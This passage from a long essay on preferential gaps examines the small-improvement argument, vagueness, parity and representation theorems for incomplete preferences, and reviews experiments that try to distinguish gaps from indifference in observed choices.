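4. If an agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, it prefers A+ to B.

If the agent were indifferent between A and B, premises 2 and 4 would imply that it prefers A+ to B, which premise 3 denies. So the agent is not indifferent, and by premise 1 it has no preference either, so it has a preferential gap between A and B. Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in 1974 with the example of a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, and still has none when the offer rises to $1,500.

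Each premise has critics. Donald Regan disputes premise 1. He holds that a fully rational agent facing a hard comparison would never conclude that neither option is better, only that it is unsure how they compare.

The objection to premise 2 is that the improvement might not make the option better in the respect being compared. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner suggested to her that the money might make the first career better as a legal career without making it better as a career. She replies that the argument works just as well for two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law. The premise holds for the bets, since A+ pays more than A whatever the weather.

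One objection to premise 3 is that the improved option is in fact better than the other, but by too little for the agent to notice. Chang has a more abstract version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. A legal career is at first so badly paid that it is worse than a given career in philosophy, and its salary then rises a dollar at a time until it is better. If one dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, there must be some salary at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and these two salaries are only a dollar apart. The reasoning is valid, but a defender of completeness will deny that one dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one. For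 an expected utility maximiser, a raise of any size can do so if the starting salary is close enough to the point of equality.

Premise 4 follows from transitivity, and *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument gives no reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. One can instead keep premises 1 to 3 and assume that preferences are complete. The agent must then be indifferent between A and B, and premise 4 is false. So the argument proves only that the first three premises, completeness and transitivity can't all be true. The usual defence of transitivity, that circular preferences expose an agent to a money pump, does not obviously help, since it assumes completeness.

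The logical point is correct, but the reversed argument requires giving up a normal feature of indifference. If two options are equally good, one can normally replace the other in any comparison. Someone who keeps completeness by rejecting premise 4 must say that the agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, but prefers A+ to A. The agent then can't treat options as interchangeable just because it is "indifferent" between them, which makes this indifference very like a preferential gap. In the rain example, there is also a reason for the gap unrelated to small improvements, namely that the agent's evidence does not settle how likely rain is.

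### The size of a gap

Half a unit does not make the agent prefer the bet on rain, but a large enough improvement will. If the probability of rain is p, then

EU(A) − EU(B) = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

With p between 0.4 and 0.6, this difference lies between −2 and 2. If A pays x more in both kinds of weather, the lowest value of the difference becomes x − 2, so the agent prefers the improved bet to B only if x is more than 2. Similarly, A's payoff must fall by more than 2 before the agent prefers B. Any change from −2 to 2 leaves the agent without a preference, so the gap is 4 units wide.

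An agent with a single probability also switches from one bet to the other at some point, and at exactly that point it is indifferent. The agent with a range of probabilities has no such point, because no fixed payment gives the two bets equal expected utility at every probability in the range. Its gap also explains when Chang's principle about the dollar is true. If the gap is 4 units wide, a step of half a unit can never take A from worse than B to better than B.

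The width depends on the range of probabilities, and the gap need not be symmetrical:

| Probability of rain | EU(A) − EU(B) | For a preference for A, add to A more than | For a preference for B, add to B more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | −1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 1 to 3 | nothing needed | 3 |
| 0 to 1 | −10 to 10 | 10 | 10 |

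The size of a gap also depends on what one adds to an option. A bonus paid only if it rains must be more than 5 for the agent to prefer A, because at a probability of 0.4 it is worth only two fifths of its face value. A bonus paid only in dry weather must be more than 3⅓. A gap between two careers may likewise be one size when measured in salary and another in days of holiday.

Some gaps may be very wide. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers versions of the argument in which the improvement is huge, and finds that they seem more promising than the original. One advantage is that nobody can attribute the missing preference to a difference too small to notice.

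### Gaps as disagreement within a set

The rain example derives the gap from a set of probabilities. Several theorems instead start from an agent's preferences, drop completeness while keeping the other conditions, and show that the preferences must be those on which all members of some set agree.

Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. In 1962 he showed that, under suitable conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences over lotteries has at least one utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. But the function also ranks options that the agent leaves unranked, so we can't recover the gaps from it.

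Using a whole set of utility functions solves this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness (and the space of prizes is compact), there is a set of utility functions such that

X ≿ Y if and only if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y on every function in the set.

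A gap between X and Y then means that some function in the set ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above X. The set is unique in a well-defined sense, but its exact membership is not fixed. For example, adding an average of two functions already in the set changes no preference, because the average ranks one option above another whenever both functions do.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, allows both probabilities and utilities to be indefinite, for finitely many states and consequences. His first theorem has a geometrical form that is easy to see in the rain example. Swapping B for A changes the agent's payoff by +10 if it rains and −10 if it is dry. In general, the agent finds a swap that changes its payoffs by a and b at least acceptable if and only if

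0.4a + 0.6b ≥ 0 and 0.6a + 0.4b ≥ 0.

On a graph of a against b, the acceptable swaps form a wedge with its point at zero. The swap (10, −10) gives −2 and 2, so it lies outside the wedge. The reverse swap, (−10, 10), is also outside, so there is a preferential gap. Sweetening A by half a unit changes the swap to (10.5, −9.5), which gives −1.5 and 2.5 and is still outside. For an agent with a single probability, the wedge widens to half the plane, so either a swap or its reverse is always acceptable. Nau proves the general result that completeness widens the wedge to a half-space and reduces the set to one function.

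The rain example is simpler than the general case because it treats utilities as settled and puts all the indefiniteness into the probabilities. Nau shows that dropping completeness does not by itself separate beliefs from values in this way. The functions in his set assign an expected utility to each consequence in each state. With the usual axiom for separating beliefs from values, he can guarantee only that at least one of these functions splits into a probability and a utility that is the same in every state. He needs a stronger axiom to get a set made up entirely of such pairs.

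The theorems fairly answer the charge that gaps are unprincipled, if the charge is that gaps lack a definite structure. They help less with the complaint about action, because an agent's preferences can fit a set of functions that the agent does not have in mind, and the theorems do not determine which of two unranked options the agent will take.

### Not knowing one's preference

Many apparent preferential gaps could be cases of ignorance. Someone who cannot decide between two careers may prefer one, or have reason to prefer one, without knowing it.

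Ignorance, however, doesn't always make an agent insensitive to small improvements. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that A is worth 2 units more to it than B and that A is worth 2 units less. If it maximises expected utility, it averages these and values the options equally. Adding half a unit to A then makes it choose A, just as if it had been indifferent. Unlike an indifferent agent, it would also give up as much as 1 unit of value to find out which option it prefers, because it could then choose the better one. Explaining the cathedral and the tower by ignorance therefore requires the further assumption that the agent can't assign probabilities to the possible differences in value, or doesn't use them.

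Chang tries to find cases in which there is nothing left to know. Someone tastes a cup of pungent Sumatra coffee and one of fragrant jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She seems to have all the relevant information, and it is hard to see who could correct her. Jeff McMahan pointed out that her memory of the coffee may be fading by the time she drinks the tea, a problem he reported having with whiskies. So Chang suggests comparing two dresses, which one can see side by side.

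Chang's reply for harder cases is weaker. An appointments committee closely studies the work of two philosophers and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks the committee has positive evidence for this verdict, and that anyone who says one of the two must be better, or both equal, must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. This shifts some of the burden of proof, but people do make systematic mistakes about difficult comparisons. She acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a gap between coffee and tea and still think that careers and theories of justice always have a ranking. Even so, the drinks example would be enough to show that some gaps are real.

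The gap in the rain example also differs from ignorance of one's own preferences. The agent knows its utilities and its range of probabilities, and can work out that it prefers neither bet. It is ignorant about the weather, so a good forecast might narrow the range and close the gap, but reflecting on its tastes would not.

A more radical objection is that there cannot be any gaps. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that for every comparative in natural language, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. (The condition excludes such things as the height of the square root of two.) If they are right, "better" leaves no gaps, and apparent gaps need some other explanation. In a companion paper, they conclude that all agents, not just rational ones, have complete preferences.

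But they also accept that people can give a comparative phrase a special meaning that violates the principle. For example, logicians call one proposition "at least as strong as" another if the first entails the second, and in many pairs neither proposition entails the other. "Prefers", as maximality defines it, is also a technical term, and whether the probability functions in the set agree doesn't depend on English grammar. The linguistic argument may be a reason to choose another word for this relation, but it does not show that agents should rank A and B.

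### Vague and indeterminate preferences

Vagueness is the next alternative to a gap. A man with thinning hair may be a borderline case, neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and losing one more hair would not change this. If "better" is vague, the law career may be a borderline case of being better than the career in philosophy, both before and after the rise in salary. Espinoza concludes in *The small improvement argument* that the argument fails because it doesn't distinguish this possibility from incomparability.

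A preferential gap is logically different from an indeterminate preference. If an agent has a gap between A and B, it is false that it prefers A, false that it prefers B, and false that it is indifferent. If its preferences are complete but indeterminate, it may not be definitely true of any one of these three attitudes that the agent has it. But it is definitely true that the agent has one of the three, because it has one on every way of making its preferences precise. The same range of probabilities could represent either agent, and both might make the same choices.

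The difference between preferential gaps and indeterminacy also matters for the money-pump argument for transitivity. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that this argument fails if rational preferences may have gaps, but works if they may be indeterminate and must be complete. He discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, who does not want to judge either at least as preferred as the other.

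Chang tells the two apart by asking how one may settle a case. If Jack has to list Herbert, who is borderline bald, as either bald or not bald, he may toss a coin, and if Jill lists Herbert the other way, they don't really disagree. But if they have to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin toss would be out of place, and if they give different answers, they have something to argue about. Chang allows that some kind of vagueness might also leave room for argument, but thinks its defenders would have to explain it.

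The bets pass her test, because two people who put the probability of rain at 0.45 and 0.55 disagree about the weather, and neither would think they could settle it by stipulating an answer. It would be absurd to decide how likely rain is by tossing a coin, even if it may be acceptable to choose a bet that way.

John Broome argues that gaps and vagueness cannot coexist. Suppose we gradually improve A until it is better than B. If the gap's upper edge is vague, then for some version of A it is false that B is better, but indeterminate whether A is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" is that if we can deny that B is better than A, but cannot deny that A is better than B, then A is better. This version of A would then be better than B, and not a borderline case, so a gap would need sharp edges. Because sharp edges are hard to believe in, Broome thinks that vagueness accounts for the whole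 region in which neither option is clearly better.

Opponents of the collapsing principle answer with cases like this one. A film needs a bald actor, and two candidates are equally good apart from their hair. Cal is definitely not bald, and Dan is a borderline case. It is false that Cal suits the part better, but not false that Dan does, so the collapsing principle implies that Dan definitely suits it better. Yet Dan suits it better only if he is bald, and whether he is bald is indeterminate. If this counterexample is sound, preferential gaps can have vague boundaries. That would fit ordinary preferences, since no ordinary person knows whether it would take 2 units or 2.1 to make them prefer a bet.

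### Parity

Chang agrees that sometimes neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but she doesn't infer that they are incomparable. She thinks they may be "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way of being comparable. Her argument assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, with each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Talentlessi is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so she works back up the series one step at a time and concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

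The argument has the form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". *Parity and Comparability* raises a different worry, that accepting the premise about small changes already rules out most of what a believer in incomparability wanted to say.

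Chang restricts the premise in a way that affects the gaps in the rain example. Suppose one state of affairs gives two people well-being of 10 and 9, and another gives them 9 and 10. If we cannot weigh one person's well-being against the other's, the most we can say is that a state is better when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. By this rule the two states are incomparable. But if the first person's well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first, so a small change has made incomparable states comparable. Chang exempts comparisons that depend on such a rule. Maximality is a rule of the same kind, with probability functions in place of people, so her argument gives no reason to classify the agent's gap between the bets as parity.

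Whether two unranked options are on a par or incomparable makes no difference to the choice set, but it matters to someone who wants to justify the choice. Chang and many other philosophers think that one can justify choosing between two options only if they are comparable. If they are right, a choice between incomparable careers cannot be justified. A choice between careers that are on a par may be justifiable, although Chang leaves it to later work to explain how.

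### The egg, the album and the ice cream

The critic in the LessWrong exchange thought that expected utility could explain the examples without preferential gaps. In one, someone moving abroad can take either a Fabergé egg or a wedding album. Both are wonderful in different ways, and tossing a coin seems a reasonable way to decide. The person then remembers that there are ten dollars inside the egg, and tossing a coin still seems reasonable. Defenders of preferential gaps take this insensitivity to the extra money as evidence for gaps. The critic suggested that the person is following a sensible policy of randomising whenever two things are hard to compare, because further thought would take more effort than it is worth.

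Suppose the person's best estimate is that the egg and the album are equally valuable. More thought might reveal a difference, but would take an afternoon. That explains why the person stops thinking and tosses a coin, but not why the person ignores the ten dollars after remembering them. By the person's estimate, the egg is now worth ten dollars more, so tossing a coin gives up five dollars on average, and taking the egg requires no more thought than tossing.

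The critic could reply that the person has no estimate, and that making one takes too much effort. But an expected utility maximiser that knows nothing in favour of either object should regard errors in both directions as equally likely, so ten dollars would again be enough to decide the choice. The explanation works only if the effort of noticing the money, or of reopening the decision, outweighs the five dollars at stake. That is quite possible for a busy person packing a suitcase, but less plausible if someone hands over the egg with the ten dollars on top.

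The critic also suggested that randomising is attractive because the more you have of something, the less valuable further units of it are. That is a reason to want a mixture of eggs and albums after many choices. In a single choice, a coin flip gets you one or the other, and its expected utility can't exceed that of the better option.

The critic was nevertheless open to the idea that options can be "sort of fine", and remain so when one of them is slightly improved, but objected to defining this by a set of probabilities. An agent short of time saves none by calculating expected utilities for every probability function in a set. This is a good objection to using such sets to model the time and effort that thinking takes, but it does not apply to DiGiovanni, who uses them because he thinks the evidence supports no single probability.

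Elliott Thornley, who has defended incomplete preferences, gives an example in which no information is missing. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. Two utility functions can represent this. One assigns 10 to pistachio, 7 to mint and 8 to mint with chips, and the other assigns them 7, 10 and 11. Both rank mint with chips above plain mint, but the first ranks pistachio above both kinds of mint and the second ranks it below both.

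The effort of thinking does not seem to explain the lack of preference here, although choosing the wrong flavour hardly matters and might not justify even a minute's thought. The person already knows that the chocolate chips, like the ten dollars, are an improvement, so if pistachio and mint were equal on the best available estimate, the chips should settle the choice without further thought. Giving the person an idle afternoon and free samples of all three flavours would also remove any need to save effort. If the person still reported no preference, the critic would have to say that the person has a slight preference but has failed to detect it. This is the explanation by ignorance again, and it is least convincing for tastes.

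## How a gap could be observed in choices

In an online discussion of whether rational agents need complete preferences, Thornley described an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A and has a preferential gap between each of these and B. His opponent objected that this was only a list of preferences, and asked what such an agent does when it receives different inputs and how it differs from a rock, which has no preferences and so also escapes the theorems about rational preference. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. This distinguishes the agent from a rock but doesn't explain how the agent would behave.

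Suppose an agent offered the weather bets takes A from a menu of A and B, B from a menu of A+ and B, and A+ from a menu of A and A+. An expected utility maximiser takes A over B only if its probability of rain is at least 0.5, and takes B over A+ only if that probability is at most 0.475, so no single probability fits all three choices. The agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 can make all three, because it has a gap between A and B and between A+ and B, and prefers A+ to A.

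### Preference as choice

No single one of these choices reveals a gap, since a maximiser with a suitable probability would make it too. Behaviour can show that an agent has a gap but can't rule one out, even over a long history. An agent with a gap may always happen to bet on rain, and its choices are then indistinguishable from those of a maximiser who thinks rain likely.

Economists often say that an agent which takes A when it could have had B has revealed a preference for A. If this is a definition of preference, completeness is trivial, and the gap appears as circular preferences instead, because the agent has "revealed" that it prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A.

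Michael Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) avoids this result by distinguishing an agent's choices from its tastes. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes the choices in his model as complete by construction but possibly intransitive, and the tastes as transitive but possibly incomplete. On this view, an agent whose choices form a circle may still have transitive tastes, because it may have had to choose between options where it had no preference.

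This makes gaps observable, but someone who interprets every cycle of choices as a gap can never discover that an agent's preferences are circular or that it made a mistake. The tests below are attempts to find patterns of choice that a gap explains better than rival explanations do.

### Sweetening one option

The small-improvement argument concerns how an agent would judge A, A+ and B. We can also test the agent's behaviour by offering it these options in pairs. The table shows what different agents do, with A+ again worth half a unit more than A.

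| Agent | Menu A, B | Menu A+, B | Menu A, A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure the probability of rain is 0.5 | either | A+ | A+ |
| Sure it is 0.45 | B | B | A+ |
| Range from 0.4 to 0.6, following maximality | either | either | A+ |
| Indifferent between everything | either | either | either |
| Single estimate that drifts between 0.4 and 0.6 | either | either | A+ |
| Sure it is 0.5, but often errs when options are close | either | usually A+ | usually A+ |

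The last column matters as much as the middle one because an agent indifferent between everything ignores the extra half unit whether the alternative is A or B. Insensitivity to sweetening is therefore evidence of a gap only if the agent responds to the same sweetening elsewhere. This also answers the question about the rock.

The menu of A and A+ also helps distinguish errors from gaps. Suppose the agent's mistakes depend only on how much is at stake. For an agent at even odds, half a unit is at stake on both menus that include A+, so if it often takes B over A+ by mistake, it should take A over A+ about as often. An agent with a gap should never take A over A+. But people probably make fewer mistakes when one option is plainly the other with money added, so some errors would still look like gaps.

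Drift is harder to exclude, because an expected utility maximiser whose estimate moves between choices can produce the same three entries as the agent with a gap. A fall from 0.5 to 0.475 is enough to explain why the agent took A over B and then B over A+. In general, a sweetening of x units requires a fall of at least x/20, so a larger sweetening makes the test more demanding. A sweetening of 1.5 units, for example, would require a fall of at least 0.075. The sweetening can't exceed 2 units here, because the agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 would then prefer the sweetened bet.

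### Choice sets

One might try to find out the whole choice set on each menu, rather than just which option the agent takes. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and A and B are both permissible on one menu, then both or neither must be permissible on any other menu that contains them. An agent following maximality breaks this condition, because it permits both A and B when they are the only options, but only B and A+ when A+ is added.

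Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a weaker condition in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006). If a menu's choice set leaves out an option Y, it must contain some option X such that Y is never permissible when X is available. Maximality satisfies this because whenever it excludes an option, it permits another that the agent prefers. An agent whose choice sets violate the strict condition but satisfy the weaker one behaves as if it had gaps and always chose a maximal option.

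Some agents with gaps violate even the weaker condition. When the menu is A, B and C, where C is the sure payment of 4.5, an agent that permits only E-admissible options excludes C. But it permits C when A is the only alternative, because C is better than A if the probability of rain is 0.4, and when B is the only alternative, because C is better than B if the probability is 0.6. This agent therefore violates the weaker condition, although it has the same beliefs as the agent following maximality.

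C is also useful against the explanation by drift. A maximiser with a drifting estimate may take A on one day and B on another, but it will never take C from this menu, because C is not best at any probability. An agent following maximality may take C. If an agent took C regularly, and not just once by accident, drift could not explain it. (The agent might be using the maximin rule, but then it would have complete preferences of another sort.)

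Nobody can observe a choice set directly. One can infer it by offering the same menu many times and noting everything the agent ever takes, but this counts every error as a permissible option and gives the agent's beliefs time to change. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Georgios Gerasimou (2021) instead let people in a laboratory select more than one option from a menu. He compared each person's selections with three models of stable preferences, which allow for indifference, gaps or both. Together, the models explained the selections of nearly 60 per cent of the people well.

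Evidence of a gap comes from how a person's selections change when the menu changes. Selecting two options doesn't by itself show a gap, because the person may consider them equally good. Offering many menus is therefore as important as letting people select several options.

### Offers to trade

Another test gives the agent one of the bets and offers to swap it for the other. An agent that is indifferent between A and B has no reason to refuse and will accept if the swap comes with any bonus, but an agent with a gap may refuse. The title of Mandler's 2009 paper, *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, suggests that trades might distinguish indifference from a gap.

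Suppose the bonus is 1 unit. An expected utility maximiser holding A refuses B plus 1 only if it thinks the probability of rain is at least 0.55. If it holds B, it refuses A plus 1 only if it thinks the probability is at most 0.45. So no maximiser with a fixed probability refuses both offers. The agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 may refuse both, because each bet could be worth up to 2 units more than the other.

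An agent that keeps A when offered B plus 1 is not turning down free money, because it does not prefer B plus 1 to A. Thornley's opponent held that turning down free money is enough for an agent to be dominated, even if it loses no money it already had. Another participant in the discussion compared the agent's refusal to a dealer's spread between buying and selling prices, and pointed out that an agent unable to compare an apple with a banana might still swap one for the other if offered a $10,000 bonus.

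The comparison with dealers also suggests how an expected utility maximiser might behave the same way. A dealer quotes a spread partly to cover the cost of handling each trade and partly because the people who want to trade may know more than he does. Similarly, someone who offers dry-weather bets and a bonus may have seen a forecast. An agent that treats the offer as evidence about the weather could refuse to swap in either direction without having a gap.

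One can control for the trouble of trading, and for suspicion of all trades, by also offering to swap A for A with 1 unit added. If either explains the refusals, the agent will refuse this offer too. To control for hidden information, one can assign the bets by lot and fix all the offers in advance, so that the agent can learn nothing about the weather from them. Neither control rules out another explanation, that the agent is attached to whatever it happens to hold.

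### Randomising

Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. selection*, contrasts tossing a coin with simply selecting an option as ways of choosing without a preference. Choosing to toss a coin doesn't by itself show that a preference is missing. An expected utility maximiser never gains by tossing a coin between bets A and B, so it won't pay for one, but it may toss a free coin if the bets are equally good. It may also leave the choice to somebody else if that saves effort or the other person knows more.

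Paying for the coin would rule out ordinary expected utility, but it would not establish a gap. An agent that follows the maximin rule has complete preferences, yet it values each bet at 4 and the coin toss M at 5, so it would pay up to 1 unit for the coin as a hedge. An agent that has a gap and follows maximality might pay the same amount or nothing.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed their experiments to separate these motives. Participants made a series of choices between a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of colours and a lottery with a known chance of the same prize. The known chance varied across the series, and for each choice participants could instead let a randomising device decide. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent at one known chance at most, so it should use the device no more than once.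 About half of the participants used it more often.

This is another form of the sweetening test, because the lottery improves from one choice to the next and the participant still doesn't choose between it and the bet. It also rules out the maximin rule, which values a coin toss between the bet and the lottery exactly halfway between the two, so that the toss is never better than both. The comparison differs from the one between A and B, where a bad result for one bet is a good result for the other.

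Some other theories with complete preferences allow people to like mixing a bet with a lottery, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a further experiment to see whether people would pay a small amount to randomise. Of those who had randomised more than once, about half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl interpret never paying as a sign of incomplete preferences and always paying as a sign of a taste for randomising. The first inference is stronger, because someone with a taste for randomising should be willing to pay something for it, but someone who always pays may still have a preferential gap.

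### Shapes of nearly equal size

A more recent experiment was designed to avoid the payments. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. In each of 12 rounds, students answered three questions. They chose a bet on the left shape, a bet on the right shape, or a random mixture of the two bets. For each bet, they also stated how high the known chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would have to be for them to choose the lottery instead. They could answer with a single number or a range. If the lottery's chance fell within the range, a random device would decide between the bet and the lottery.

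Everyone prefers winning the prize to not winning it, so any gap in this experiment has to come from beliefs about the shapes rather than from values. The rain example is similar. A student who maximises expected utility gives single numbers that add up to 100 per cent, and mixes the bets only if both numbers are 50.

Suppose a student reports a range from 45 to 55 per cent for both bets, and a lottery offers a 54 per cent chance of winning. By reporting the range for the left bet, the student chose a coin toss between that bet and the lottery when the lottery itself was available, and likewise for the right bet. If the student's preferences are complete, the student considers each coin toss at least as good as the lottery.

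Now assume that the student may like mixing but never dislikes it. Tossing another coin, to decide which of the two coin tosses to take, must then be at least as good as the lottery too. This yields the lottery half of the time, and otherwise one of the bets at random. A randomly selected bet wins with a chance of exactly 50 per cent, whichever shape is larger. The overall chance of the prize is therefore

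½ × 54% + ½ × 50% = 52%.

So the student would have to consider a 52 per cent chance of the prize at least as good as a 54 per cent chance. Nobody who wants the prize thinks that, and Halevy and colleagues conclude that answers like these come from incomplete preferences.

The students' answers fitted expected utility in 53 per cent of all rounds. The students mixed the two bets to some degree in 63 per cent of all rounds. Of the rounds with mixing, Halevy and colleagues attribute 32 per cent to indifference, and find that complete preferences with a taste for mixing could explain another 38 per cent. Neither explanation fits the remaining 30 per cent.

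The best evidence that gaps differ from indifference comes from a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles, with almost the same areas. Students found the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. But half of them put both bets at exactly 50 per cent for the squares, compared with only 18 per cent for the rectangles. The share who gave at least one range rose from 32 per cent for the squares to 54 per cent for the rectangles. Squares can be compared by one length, whereas comparing rectangles requires trading height against width. A single probability of being right would not explain why the students treated the two pairs so differently.

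Errors probably explain some of the results. In at least one round, 73 per cent of all the students gave answers that no complete preference with a taste for mixing could explain, and 19 per cent did so in five or more rounds. Among the 90 who did best on a quiz about the instructions, the figures were 63 and 12 per cent, so misunderstanding seems to contribute, but most of the effect remains. Halevy and colleagues also considered whether the students were minimising regret, but 73 per cent of the rounds with a range were inconsistent with that rule, often because the ranges were too wide.

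### Paying to postpone

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and their co-authors retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones in the shop, and bought neither. He would have bought either if it had been the only one there. An agent that postpones choosing only when it lacks a preference would behave like this, but so would a maximiser who took a second good encyclopedia as a sign that it was worth looking further.

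In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer used postponement to test for preferential gaps. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Participants could commit to a lottery or to a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or they could keep both options open without the bonus and choose a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted people as having a gap if they preferred keeping the options open to either commitment.

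In the weather example, this agent gives up A+ and B+ today so that it can choose between A and B later. A maximiser never does this if it will learn nothing in the meantime, but waiting can be worth a lot if a forecast is coming. Suppose a maximiser's probability is now 0.5, and it expects a forecast to move that to 0.4 or 0.6. It values either bet at 5 now but expects to have a bet worth 6 later, so it would give up to 1 unit to wait. People may likewise learn within a week how much they need the cash.

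Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people who postpone choose more consistently when they do choose. They offered menus of two to five headsets, similar in price but with different features. Some participants had to choose from every menu, while others could also answer "I'm not choosing now". One in four participants would win a headset from a randomly selected menu. A winner who had postponed on that menu then had to choose and lost £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other, while a winner who changed an earlier choice lost more.

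The analysis covers 282 people. About a third of those who could postpone did so at least once, and this group postponed on nearly half of the menus. Leaving out the menus on which people postponed, 71 per cent of those who could postpone made choices that fit a single ranking of the headsets, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. One would expect this difference if gaps cause inconsistent choices and postponing lets people avoid making them.

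The difference arises partly because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to be inconsistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test. The corrected figures are about 61 and 57 per cent, a much smaller difference. In a separate experiment with money lotteries, they found no significant overall difference in consistency.

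A questionnaire about indecisiveness gives stronger support. Among the people who had to choose, 70 per cent of the most decisive third were consistent, against 47 per cent of the least decisive third. Among those who could postpone, the figures were 72 and 78 per cent. Being forced to choose seems to have made choices less consistent mainly for people who find decisions hard.

It is less clear what postponement reveals. In one of the experiments, participants could try out the headphones before making their final choice, so they may have postponed to get more information. In the other, they learned nothing new but postponed about as often. However, in the experiment with the trial, 58 people also postponed on menus with a single headset, where they had nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis and acknowledge that nobody can identify gaps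 from postponement alone.

Treating postponement as the mark of a gap has a further problem. If no information is coming, an agent that applies maximality to whole plans will not pay to postpone either. Postponing and then taking A is worse than taking A+ now, and the same holds for B and B+. Tossing a coin later between A and B is also worse than tossing one now between A+ and B+. So a gap alone does not explain why a person would pay for nothing but delay. They may dislike deciding, or may expect to discover what they want. Sen distinguished tentative incompleteness, which results from limited information, from assertive incompleteness, which results from an unresolved conflict of values. Postponement makes more sense as a response to the tentative sort.

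### Letting people say they do not know

The most direct approach is to ask people how they rank their options. Nielsen and Rigotti had 639 people compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, people could rank one gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. In another part of the experiment, they compared the same pairs but had to rank one above the other.

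Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to answer carefully. They used each person's answers to estimate their preferences, then based their pay on what the estimate implied about gambles they hadn't seen. Answering "I don't know" about a pair of gambles kept that pair out of the estimate. An indifferent person would do better to report indifference, because that answer adds useful information to the estimate.

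In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, 39 per cent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but they gave that answer in only about 2 to 3 per cent of all comparisons. They reported indifference somewhat more often, in about 4.5 per cent. Participants seem to have understood the difference between the two answers, because when they were asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. They also tended to report indifference when the gambles were similar and to say they did not know when the gambles were very different.

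One of the checks resembles the sweetening test. If someone can't rank a gamble against a fixed alternative, they shouldn't prefer the alternative to a better version of that gamble. When people did state a preference between the better version and the alternative, they preferred the better version 87 per cent of the time. The figure was 89 per cent when they had been indifferent between the original gamble and the alternative, so the check shows that the answers are somewhat consistent but doesn't distinguish gaps from indifference.

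Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps people reported come from unsettled attitudes to risk, whereas the agent's gap in the rain example comes entirely from its beliefs. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent reported a gap at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. In a version with known probabilities, the figure was 37 per cent. The conclusion doesn't conflict with the experiment on shapes, where attitudes to risk couldn't affect the choices, but it does mean that sets of probabilities can't represent all the gaps that people report.

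The comparison with forced choice is relevant to Mandler's idea that gaps become intransitive choices. When people had to choose, 4 per cent of their choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 per cent of the strict preferences they stated when other answers were available. Of the violations under forced choice, 29 per cent involved a pair that the same person had elsewhere marked as equal or unrankable, but so did 22 per cent of the transitive choices. Gaps may well contribute to intransitive choice, but they don't account for most of it in this experiment.

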